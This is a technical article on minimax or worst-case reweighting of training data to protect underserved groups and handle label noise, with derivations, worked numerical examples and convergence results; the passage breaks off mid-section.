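# Minimax Reweighting of Training Data Against Group Bias and Label Noise

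## Group bias, wrong labels and the idea of weighting examples

Minimax reweighting is a method of training classifiers that gives some examples more weight than others. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by kind of bird or patients by whether they are at risk of a disease. It learns from examples that come with an answer, called a label. Minimax reweighting considers reweighted versions of the training data that are close to the original, finds the one on which the classifier currently does worst, and trains the classifier on it.

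Researchers use the method mainly to protect groups that ordinary training serves badly. A reversed version chooses the weights that make the classifier look as good as possible, which discounts examples whose labels are probably wrong. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the worst-case idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

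### Average loss and weighted loss

Training needs a number for how badly the classifier does on a single example, and that number is the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average over all $n$ examples:

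$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Weighted training replaces the equal shares $1/n$ with nonnegative shares $q_i$ that add up to one, and minimises $\sum_i q_i \ell_i(\theta)$. The weight $w_i = n q_i$ is often easier to interpret, since it equals 1 for an example that counts as usual. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the objective as adding a second copy of the example to the data. Gradient descent moves the parameters in many small steps. Each example contributes to a step in the direction that would lower its own loss, and its weight multiplies that contribution. Because the weights must average 1, raising one example's weight requires lowering another's.

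### Why a small group tends to do worse

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the mechanism with a toy problem. There are two groups of people. Everyone in one group has the value −1, and everyone in the other has the value +1. The model is a single number $\theta$ that should be close to everyone's values, and the loss for each person is the squared distance between $\theta$ and that person's value.

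Suppose that 90% of people are in the first group. The average loss is then $0.9(\theta+1)^2 + 0.1(\theta-1)^2$, and its minimum lies at the mean, $\theta = -0.8$. The majority's loss there is 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24. The average is only 0.36 because the minority is small, even though it contributes 0.324 of that 0.36. Moving to $\theta = 0$ would give both groups a loss of 1, but the average would nearly triple, so this is not the ERM solution. With absolute distance in place of squared distance, the best $\theta$ is exactly −1, and the minority has no influence on it.

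Hashimoto and colleagues call this combination of low average loss and high loss in a small group "representation disparity", and give the example of speech recognisers that do well overall but badly on minority accents. Below, group bias means that the classifier's errors are systematically more common in one group than in another, even though the labels may all be correct. Small size alone does not produce this bias. If one value of $\theta$ had suited both groups, the minority would not have been harmed by its small share of the data. The bias arises when the groups favour different values of $\theta$ and one group has more influence on the fit.

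The groups need not be demographic. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can label most photographs correctly from the background alone. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy falls in the small groups where this shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land.

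### Wrong labels

Label noise is a different defect, in which the recorded label differs from the true one. Changing the model or the weights does not correct the label. Medical images are a familiar example, because labelling them takes expertise and experts disagree. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several patterns. Errors may affect all classes alike (symmetric noise), mostly give one class the label of a similar-looking one (asymmetric noise), or depend on the individual image, so that ambiguous images are mislabelled more often.

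For questions about groups, the distribution of label errors across groups matters most. Jo and colleagues give each group $g$ its own noise rate $\eta_g$, so that a label in that group stays correct with probability $1-\eta_g$ and otherwise changes to one of the other classes at random. Noise is symmetric when all groups have the same rate. In what they call subgroup-concentrated noise, only certain groups have wrong labels. Such a group can have many wrong labels while the overall error rate stays low. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a fifth of its labels are wrong and all other labels are correct, only 1% of all labels are wrong.

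Group bias and label noise can also be mixed together in the same records. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postpartum depression. Mothers from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated, so medical records may miss more of their cases. A classifier trained on those records can then underestimate the risk in these groups because the labels are wrong, not because it fits the groups poorly.

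### One signal, two opposite remedies

Weighting schemes usually work from the loss, because it is available for every example without extra computation. The central difficulty is that a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one can have the same loss. Suppose two photographs with land in the background are both labelled "waterbird", but one shows a duck standing in a field and the other shows a sparrow that the annotator mislabelled. A classifier that relies on the background gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 for both, so both have a loss of 2.30. The duck should count for more, because it is evidence against the background shortcut, while the sparrow should count for less or not at all.

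Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, sort older weighting methods by whether an example's weight rises or falls with its loss. Methods in which weight rises, such as focal loss and AdaBoost, which builds a strong classifier out of weak ones, suit data with rare classes. Methods in which it falls, such as self-paced learning, which begins with the easy examples, suit noisy labels. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, had already called these "two contradicting ideas" and observed that neither fits data that are both imbalanced and noisy.

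Such data are common, and the two defects tend to make each other worse. Rare classes typically have a higher share of wrong labels, according to *CARE* (2026), so giving those classes more weight also gives more weight to a disproportionate number of errors. Giving less weight to examples the model is uncertain about causes a different problem, because a model can be very uncertain about a rare-class example whose label is correct. Reward modelling, a step in training language models in which a second model learns to score answers from human preferences, has both defects. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* that annotators cover only a small part of the possible prompts and disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements.

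It is hard to see how a method that uses only the training loss could resolve this ambiguity. Ren and colleagues argue that the problem is ill-defined until somebody specifies what unbiased data would look like, and they use a small, clean validation set to guide the weights. Jo and colleagues also use a small validation set, in their case with group labels, and compare its features with those of the training examples. Both methods use information that the loss does not contain. Minimax reweighting in its basic form does not, and much of the later argument about it concerns this difference.

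### Measuring the distance between two weightings

A worst-case method needs a limit on how far the weights may stray, and f-divergences provide one. Let $P$ be the original data, with share $p_i = 1/n$ for each example, and let $Q$ be a reweighted version with shares $q_i$. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average under $P$ of $f$ applied to the weights:

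$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when every weight is 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, and the χ² divergence uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. Some papers, including Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), put a factor of ½ in front of χ², so a radius of 1 in those papers allows as much reweighting as a radius of 2 under the definition here.

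For the toy problem, the table lists the distance from the original data and the best value of $\theta$ under the new weights as weight moves from the 90% majority to the 10% minority.

| Minority's share of total weight | Weight per minority / majority example | χ² | KL | Best $\theta$ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ERM) | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
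| 20% | 2 / 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 5 / 0.56 | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 | 9 | 2.30 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Doubling the minority's weight adds little to either the χ² or the KL divergence. Extreme weights increase χ² far more than KL, because the square grows faster than $t \log t$.

A finite KL or χ² divergence also prevents $Q$ from giving weight to examples outside the training set. A photograph that is not in the training set has an original share of zero, so giving it any weight makes the ratio $q/p$ infinite. For KL and χ², the function $f$ grows faster than its argument, so the divergence is infinite too and no finite radius admits such a $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues note that other divergences grow more slowly and stay finite for such a $Q$. Total variation, with $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, is an example. For these divergences, researchers usually add an explicit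 restriction to existing examples. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one dataset into another, do allow new points.

The method can give ten minority examples the weight of a hundred, but it adds no new examples, and any chance peculiarities of those ten remain. It cannot help a group that is missing from the data. It also cannot correct a wrong label, only raise or lower its influence.

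### The minimax problem

All reweightings within a chosen radius $\rho$ of the original data form the uncertainty set (Kuhn and colleagues say "ambiguity set"). The training problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The minimax problem can be seen as a game between two players. The inner player, usually called the adversary, moves weight towards the examples on which the current classifier has the highest loss, as far as the radius permits. The outer player adjusts the classifier to do as well as possible, given that the adversary will always respond this way. The adversary is just a maximisation, which for the common divergences reduces to a small problem with one or two unknowns. This procedure is known in the literature as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), but this report uses the plainer name worst-case reweighting.

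At $\rho = 0$ the uncertainty set contains only the original data, and the problem reduces to ERM. At a very large radius the adversary can put all the weight on the single worst example. For a radius in between, Duchi and Namkoong explain that if the population on which the classifier is later used lies within the radius, the classifier's average loss on that population cannot exceed the worst-case value. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives best-case reweighting, which *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses to shrink the weight of high-loss examples on the guess that their labels are wrong.

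### Measuring results by group

Average accuracy is a poor guide here for the same reason that average loss is. The usual replacement is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. This is a demanding measure, but it can still be misleading. If only 10% of a group has a disease, a classifier that never predicts the disease is right for 90% of the group but misses every case.

Fairness research therefore also compares particular kinds of prediction between groups. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat Y$ for the predicted one and $G$ for the group. Ionescu and colleagues use two differences:

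$$\text{demographic parity difference} = P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A) - P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B),$$

$$\text{FNR difference} = P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1, G=A) - P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1, G=B).$$

Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, regardless of the truth. Another measure compares false negative rates (FNR), the share of true cases that the classifier misses. A difference of zero means parity on either measure. Demographic parity makes little sense where the groups differ in fact, as men and women do in their rates of breast cancer. The false negative rate matters most where a missed case is dangerous, so it is prominent in medicine. In criminal justice, false positives may be the greater worry.

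Both are differences, so they can shrink because one group's results improve or because the other's get worse. If a screening model misses 30 of every 100 true cases in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B, it can reach parity by finding ten more in A or by missing ten more in B. A gain for one group that makes results worse for another is an error shift, and readers can't detect it from the difference alone.

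### Fixed and adaptive weights

Weights can also be set without a minimax game. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes static weights, which stay fixed during training, from dynamic weights, which change with the model. A simple static scheme gives each of $K$ groups the same total weight, so each example in a group of size $n_k$ gets weight $1/(K n_k)$. ERM is also static, with equal weights on all examples.

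A subtler static scheme, from Kamiran and Calders, aims to make group and label look statistically independent. Each example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})},$$

which is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than independence would predict. It does not simply favour small groups. In one of the settings that Ionescu and colleagues simulate, group A is 20% of the data and 13.5% of its members have the condition, against 10% in group B. The formula then gives true cases in A a weight of about 0.79 and true cases in B about 1.07. Group A is the minority, and its patients count for less.

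Worst-case weights depend on the current losses, so they change as the classifier does. In the toy problem, a designer who fixes all the weight on the minority drives $\theta$ to +1 and leaves the majority with a loss of 4. The adversary in the minimax game never does this, however large the radius. Once $\theta$ passes 0, the majority has the higher loss, so the adversary shifts weight back to it and the solution settles at 0. With a small χ² radius of 0.11, the adversary can at most double the minority's weight, and $\theta$ stops at −0.6.

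Adaptive weights thus correct themselves, which fixed weights cannot do, and they do not need a predefined list of groups. Fixed weights of the kinds above do need that list, but they do not give a mislabelled example extra weight just because it is hard to fit. Adaptive weights can, and the radius $\rho$ limits how much extra weight the example gets.

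## How the worst-case weights are computed

How much extra weight the radius allows an example follows from solving the inner maximisation. Hold the classifier fixed, so that each of the $n$ examples has a known loss $\ell_i$, and treat the weights $w_i = nq_i$ as the unknowns:

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i = 1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i f(w_i)\le\rho .$$

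### From n weights to one threshold

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrangian, which attaches a price to each constraint and moves it into the objective. Let $\nu$ be the price on the average weight and $\lambda\ge 0$ the price on the divergence. After regrouping, the Lagrangian is

$$\nu+\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\big[\,w_i(\ell_i-\nu)-\lambda f(w_i)\,\big].$$

The constraints tied the weights together, but here each weight sits in a term of its own, so the maximisation splits into $n$ small problems. The largest value of one term is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell_i-\nu)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. This gives the dual problem:

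$$\text{worst-case loss}=\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\nu}\Big\{\nu+\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\nu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Any pair of multipliers with $\lambda \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the multiplier terms are never negative for weights inside the uncertainty set. Duchi and Namkoong rely on Shapiro's theorem that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss. This replaces a search over $n$ weights with a search over two numbers. At the optimum, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the radius.

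For the χ² divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$. Write $r$ for its radius, so that the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ may be at most $r$. Setting the derivative of one term to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\nu-2\lambda(w_i-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i=\frac{\ell_i-(\nu-2\lambda)}{2\lambda}.$$

The formula turns negative when $\ell_i$ is below $\nu-2\lambda$, and the best allowed weight is then zero. Call this cut-off $\eta$, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since the weights must average 1, $2\lambda$ has to equal the average of $(\ell_j-\eta)_+$, and

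$$w_i=\frac{(\ell_i-\eta)_+}{\frac1n\sum_j(\ell_j-\eta)_+}.$$

Examples with loss below $\eta$ get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds $\eta$. The radius determines the threshold. As long as the constraint binds, $\eta$ solves

$$\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2=(1+r)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big)^2,$$

and a larger $r$ pushes $\eta$ up, which concentrates the weight on fewer examples. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find $\eta$ by bisection, which takes negligible time next to computing the gradients. Eliminating $\lambda$ from the dual leaves a problem in $\eta$ alone:

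$$\text{worst-case loss}=\min_\eta\Big\{\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of χ², including those by Levy and colleagues, Duchi and Namkoong, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*DORO*, 2021). These papers have $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ in place of the $\sqrt{1+r}$ above. Papers that study shrinking radii also divide by the sample size, so $r=2\rho/n$. Copying a radius from one paper into another's code can therefore double or halve the intended amount of reweighting, or change it by a factor of thousands.

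### Ten examples

If eight training examples from a majority group each have a loss of 0.2 and two from a minority group each have a loss of 1.0, the average loss over all ten is 0.36.

At $r=1$ the threshold is $\eta=0.04$. The majority loss of 0.2 exceeds it by 0.16 and the minority loss of 1.0 exceeds it by 0.96, so the average excess is $0.8\times0.16+0.2\times0.96=0.32$. Dividing each excess by 0.32 gives weights of 0.5 and 3. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is $0.8\times0.25+0.2\times4=1$, which equals the radius. The worst-case loss is $0.8\times0.5\times0.2+0.2\times3\times1.0=0.68$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is half of 0.32, or 0.16, so raising $r$ from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.016 to the worst-case loss.

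At $r=4$ the threshold reaches 0.2, the majority's own loss. The majority's weight falls to 0, the minority's rises to 5, and the worst-case loss is 1.0. A larger radius changes nothing, because all the weight is already on the highest loss. In general, a group with share $p$ of the data can receive all the weight once $r$ reaches $1/p-1$, so a designer can choose the radius from a group's size.

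### Other divergences

The χ² divergence belongs to the Cressie–Read family, which has one member for each value of a parameter $k$:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

For $k=2$ this is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Duchi and Namkoong give the dual for every $k>1$, with $k_*=k/(k-1)$:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{k_*}\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\}.$$

The threshold works as before, but the weight above it is now proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)^{1/(k-1)}$. The weight grows as the cube root of the excess loss at $k=4$, linearly at $k=2$, and as the square at $k=1.5$. A smaller $k$ penalizes large weights less, so more of the weight goes to the highest losses.

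As $k$ grows the curve flattens towards a step, where every example above the threshold gets the same weight. That limit is CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, but only if the radius grows along with $k$. With $\rho$ fixed, the worst-case loss falls back to the ordinary average. Setting $\rho=f_k(1/\alpha)$ makes the factor in front tend to $1/\alpha$, and the dual becomes

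$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_++\eta\Big\}.$$

Here the uncertainty set contains every reweighting in which no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. The best threshold $\eta$ is the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceed. Examples with loss above $\eta$ get weight $1/\alpha$, those below $\eta$ get zero weight, and those at $\eta$ share the remaining weight.

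At the other end, as $k$ approaches 1, the family reaches the KL divergence. The derivative of $t\log t-t+1$ is $\log t$, so with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$ the condition on each weight is $\ell_i-\nu=\tau\log w_i$. This gives

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\frac1n\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The KL worst case gives every example a positive weight, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply weight rises with loss. Hanselle and colleagues use the corresponding objective, $\tau\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i\exp(\ell_i/\tau)\big)$, inside each training batch. Flipping the sign of the loss inside the exponential and of the whole expression gives the best-case version, which discounts high losses. Duchi and Namkoong note that the KL worst case over a whole population is finite only if the average of an exponential of the loss is finite, whereas the χ² worst case requires only a finite average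 of the squared loss.

The table applies these rules to the ten examples, then to the same data with one majority example's loss raised from 0.2 to 2.0.

| Rule | Weights at loss 0.2 / 1.0 | Weighted loss | Weights at 0.2 / 1.0 / 2.0 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 / 1 | 0.36 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| χ², r = 1 | 0.5 / 3 | 0.68 | 0.41 / 1.79 / 3.52 |
| KL, τ = 0.4 | 0.44 / 3.24 | 0.72 | 0.09 / 0.66 / 8.05 |
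| χ², r = 4 | 0 / 5 | 1.00 | 0 / 1.67 / 6.67 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 / 5 | 1.00 | 0 / 2.5 / 5 |

With only two loss values, the choice of divergence hardly matters. The weights must average 1, so the minority's weight determines the majority's, and the rules can differ only in how much weight they give the minority. With a third loss value, the rules distribute weight differently. CVaR still caps each weight at 5, so the two minority examples share the one remaining place at the cap and average 2.5 each. Under KL with $\tau=0.4$, a single example takes 80% of all the weight, and the minority examples' weights fall below the 1 they would have under ERM.

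Part of that jump comes from fixing $\tau$ instead of the radius. A fixed $\tau$ penalizes divergence without capping it, and the KL divergence of the weights triples from 0.47 to 1.47 when the outlying loss appears. Keeping it at 0.47 requires raising $\tau$ to about 0.77, which gives weights of 0.43, 1.23 and 4.50. Many implementations fix $\tau$ because it is simpler, so the same setting can produce mild reweighting early in training and extreme reweighting later.

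### Small radii and the variance of the loss

When $r$ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the χ² problem has a simpler reading. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss and $s$ its standard deviation. Because the weights average 1, the gain over the average loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\sqrt r\,s,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $w_i=1+\sqrt r\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, which is a legitimate set of weights as long as none is negative. The worst-case loss is then

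$$\bar\ell+\sqrt r\,s,$$

the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the ten-example data $s=0.32$, so the formula gives $0.36+0.32=0.68$ at $r=1$, as before. It holds up to $r=4$, where the majority's weight reaches zero.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive this expansion and bound its error where it is not exact. The true worst case never exceeds the formula, and it falls short by at most $r$ times the range of the losses. In the altered data from the table, at $r=4$, the formula gives 1.70 and the exact value is 1.67. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, give the expansion with $\sqrt{\rho s^2/n}$, which is correct for $(t-1)^2$, but their fast algorithm uses $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, for which the term is $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$.

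The equivalence is useful for computation because the minimax version is convex whenever the loss is. The worst-case loss is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, and weighted averages and maxima of convex functions are convex. Penalising the standard deviation directly usually gives a non-convex problem, in which gradient descent can stop at a poor local minimum.

The variance reading also explains why some papers let the radius shrink with the sample size. With $r=2\rho/n$, the added term is the size of ordinary sampling error, and the worst-case loss on the sample becomes a cautious estimate of the average loss in the population. In one problem constructed in the 2016 variance paper, the gap to the best achievable loss shrinks at a rate of $\log n/n$ with this method, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for ERM. A shrinking radius protects against an unlucky sample, but protecting a group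 takes a fixed radius, because a group that is 10% of the population stays 10% as the data grows.

### Training while the weights change

Everything above assumes a fixed classifier. In training, the losses change at every step, and the weights change with them. Because the weights already maximise the weighted loss, a small change in them has no first-order effect on that loss, so the gradient of the worst-case loss is the weighted average of the examples' gradients, $\tfrac1n\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$.

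For each gradient step, the direct method computes the loss on every example, finds $\eta$ and sets the weights. Levy and colleagues calculate that, for convex losses, it needs on the order of $n/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, solves ERM with about $1/\epsilon^2$, so the direct method is impractical for a dataset of a million images.

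One way around this is to use the CVaR dual, which for a fixed $\eta$ is an average over examples, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together. With $\alpha=0.2$, a sampled example whose loss is above $\eta$ contributes its gradient with weight 5 and raises $\eta$ by four small units. An example below $\eta$ contributes no gradient and lowers $\eta$ by one unit. These changes balance when a fifth of the examples lie above $\eta$. Hashimoto and colleagues use a related scheme that alternates between fitting the model for a fixed $\eta$ and searching for a better $\eta$.

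The dual of the constrained χ² problem is harder to train with because it also contains $\lambda$. Its terms have the form $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2/(4\lambda)$, so a single sampled gradient can be very large when $\lambda$ is small. In the ten-example data, $\lambda$ drops to zero when $r$ exceeds 4. Namkoong and Duchi report that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on this dual failed in all their simulations, even when they kept $\lambda$ above a slowly decreasing lower bound.

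They return to the minimax problem and train both sides of the game. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw one example $i$ with probability $q_i$, its current share of the weight.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ for that example. The sampling already accounts for its weight.
3. Estimate the whole vector of losses by $\ell_i/q_i$ for the drawn example and 0 for all others, which is correct on average. Use this estimate to move the shares towards higher loss, and project them back into the uncertainty set.

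The projection appears to require processing all $n$ shares, but for χ², a balanced search tree that stores partial sums cuts the work to order $\log n$ per step. Very small shares would make $\ell_i/q_i$ erratic, so for $k>1$ Namkoong and Duchi also keep every share above a minimum. On 723,969 Reuters news documents, their method quickly came within about 2% of the optimum, although full gradient descent eventually reached a lower loss.

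The guarantee is strong only for small radii. The number of steps grows with $\rho$, and since $r=2\rho/n$, $\rho$ grows in proportion to the dataset size $n$ when $r$ is fixed. Levy and colleagues point out that for such radii the bound is worse than the direct method's.

### Why small batches bias the weights

Neural networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data. Computing worst-case weights within each batch is simple, but it introduces a bias that ERM does not have. In ERM, the average of the batch losses equals the loss on the whole dataset. The worst-case loss involves a maximum, and when each batch's maximum is computed from only that batch's examples, the average of these maximums need not equal the maximum over the whole dataset.

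For the ten examples, the true worst-case loss at $r=1$ is 0.68. In a batch of one, the only example must have weight 1, so the method is plain ERM and the average batch value is 0.36. When batches are drawn with replacement, the average is 0.49 for batches of two and 0.64 for batches of ten. The weights also depend on which examples are in the batch. In a batch of ten, a lone minority example gets weight 4, two get 3 each, and three get about 2.5 each. If the batch contains no minority examples, every weight is 1.

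*Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) deals with the bias by enlarging the subsample during training until it covers the whole dataset. Levy and colleagues instead keep the batch size $m$ fixed and bound the bias. For CVaR, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, so halving $\alpha$ requires doubling $m$ to keep the same bound. For the constrained χ² problem, the bias shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{(1+r)/m}$, and for the fixed-penalty version it shrinks faster, as $1/m$. These bounds are tight, up to constant or logarithmic factors, when the loss takes only two values.

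Their second method removes almost all the bias with a modest amount of computation. It computes a weighted gradient on a small batch and adds a correction from a larger batch of random size, where each doubling of the size is half as likely as the one before. The correction is the gradient on the larger batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of drawing that batch size. On average, the corrections add up so that the result has the same expectation as a gradient from a very large batch. With a starting size of 10, matching the expectation of a batch of 10,240 takes 110 examples per step on average. For CVaR, this method gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, and they prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better.

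For the constrained χ² problem, the correction can have very high variance, so they optimise the penalised version over a series of ranges of $\lambda$, each half the previous one. The computation required grows as $r/\epsilon^3$, while the proven minimum is $r/\epsilon^2$, and they leave open whether the gap can be closed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) also replaces the constraint with a penalty, for general f-divergences.

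The simple method worked best in experiments by Levy and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. They used two datasets, one mixing 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones and the other consisting of ImageNet photographs. The simple method's bias was already small for almost every batch size above 10, far below the worst-case bounds, and the corrected method was slower because its gradients varied more. With batches of 50 to 5,000, the simple method needed 9 to 16 times less work than the direct method on digits and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. With a χ² penalty on ImageNet and a batch size of 5,000, it came within 2% of the optimum in 16.5 minutes, while the direct method took 380 minutes.

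Solving the problem well reduced loss on the worst digit subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, but improved accuracy there only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1. The convergence guarantees assume a convex loss, which holds for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. The bounds on mini-batch bias do not need convexity, so they also apply to deep networks.

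### How much data robustness costs

A method can solve the minimax problem on the training sample exactly and still do badly on the population the sample came from. Duchi and Namkoong measure this by the excess worst-case loss: the trained model's worst-case loss on the population, minus the lowest that any model in the class could achieve. For losses between 0 and a bound $M$, and up to logarithmic factors, they show that it shrinks as

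$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For $k\ge2$, which includes χ², the rate is $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the excess takes four times the data. Below $k=2$ the rate is slower because the dual depends on the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}$. A high power makes that average depend heavily on rare, very large losses, which a sample may not contain.

This effect occurs even with χ². Suppose the loss is $M$ for one person in a thousand and 0 for everyone else. That person adds $0.001M$ to the average, but at $r=1$ the worst-case loss is about $0.033M$, roughly 30 times as much. A sample of 500 people has a 61% chance of including nobody with loss $M$, in which case the estimated worst-case loss is zero. Duchi and Namkoong use two-valued losses like this one to prove a matching lower bound, so no estimator can converge faster than the rate for every population.

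However, this rate describes the hardest populations. For a fixed population that meets certain smoothness conditions, they also prove that the estimated parameters converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, even for small $k$. The practical risk is that nobody knows in advance which kind of population they have.

Their upper bound is also limited by its dependence on a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every model in the class closely at every input. This number is infinite for some simple classes. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the example of classifiers that label a number 1 if it falls inside some interval and 0 otherwise. Any two different intervals give opposite labels at some point, so no finite set of functions can closely approximate all of these classifiers at every input.

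They use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs assigned to the sample points. Their bound on the excess worst-case loss shrinks as $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$. The table compares the two rates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| k | Weight above the threshold grows as | Duchi and Namkoong's rate | Data needed to halve the bound | Zhou and Liu's rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
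|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | cube root of the excess | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | $n^{-3/8}$ | 6.3 times |
| 2 (χ²) | the excess | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| 1.5 | its square | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| 1.2 | its fifth power | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |

The newer bound is slower at every finite $k$, so it is useful for the classes that the older one cannot handle. Even there, it needs a separate estimate of the complexity. Zhou and Liu obtain that estimate from the same kind of covering number in their worked cases, which are linear classifiers, Gaussian kernels and networks with one hidden layer. The interval classifiers would need another method.

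In their simulations with a linear classifier on synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped, test loss fell faster with sample size when $k$ was larger, which agrees qualitatively with the theory. At small sample sizes, larger $k$ did worse, which they attribute to the constants in the bound.

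## Protecting groups that are not labelled

Computing the worst-case weights requires only the losses, so the method works on data without group labels. Such data are common. United States lending rules generally forbid lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex but still require them to lend fairly, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). The operator of a speech recogniser may not know which accents to worry about. Hashimoto and colleagues study what worst-case reweighting can guarantee for groups that nobody has identified. Their guarantee requires knowing a lower limit on the share of the smallest group.

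### A bound on every group's loss

They treat the population $P$ as a mixture of $K$ groups,

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_k P_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of group $k$ and $P_k$ is the distribution of its members' examples. The trainer knows neither the shares nor the distributions, and perhaps not even $K$. The aim is to keep the worst-group risk low:

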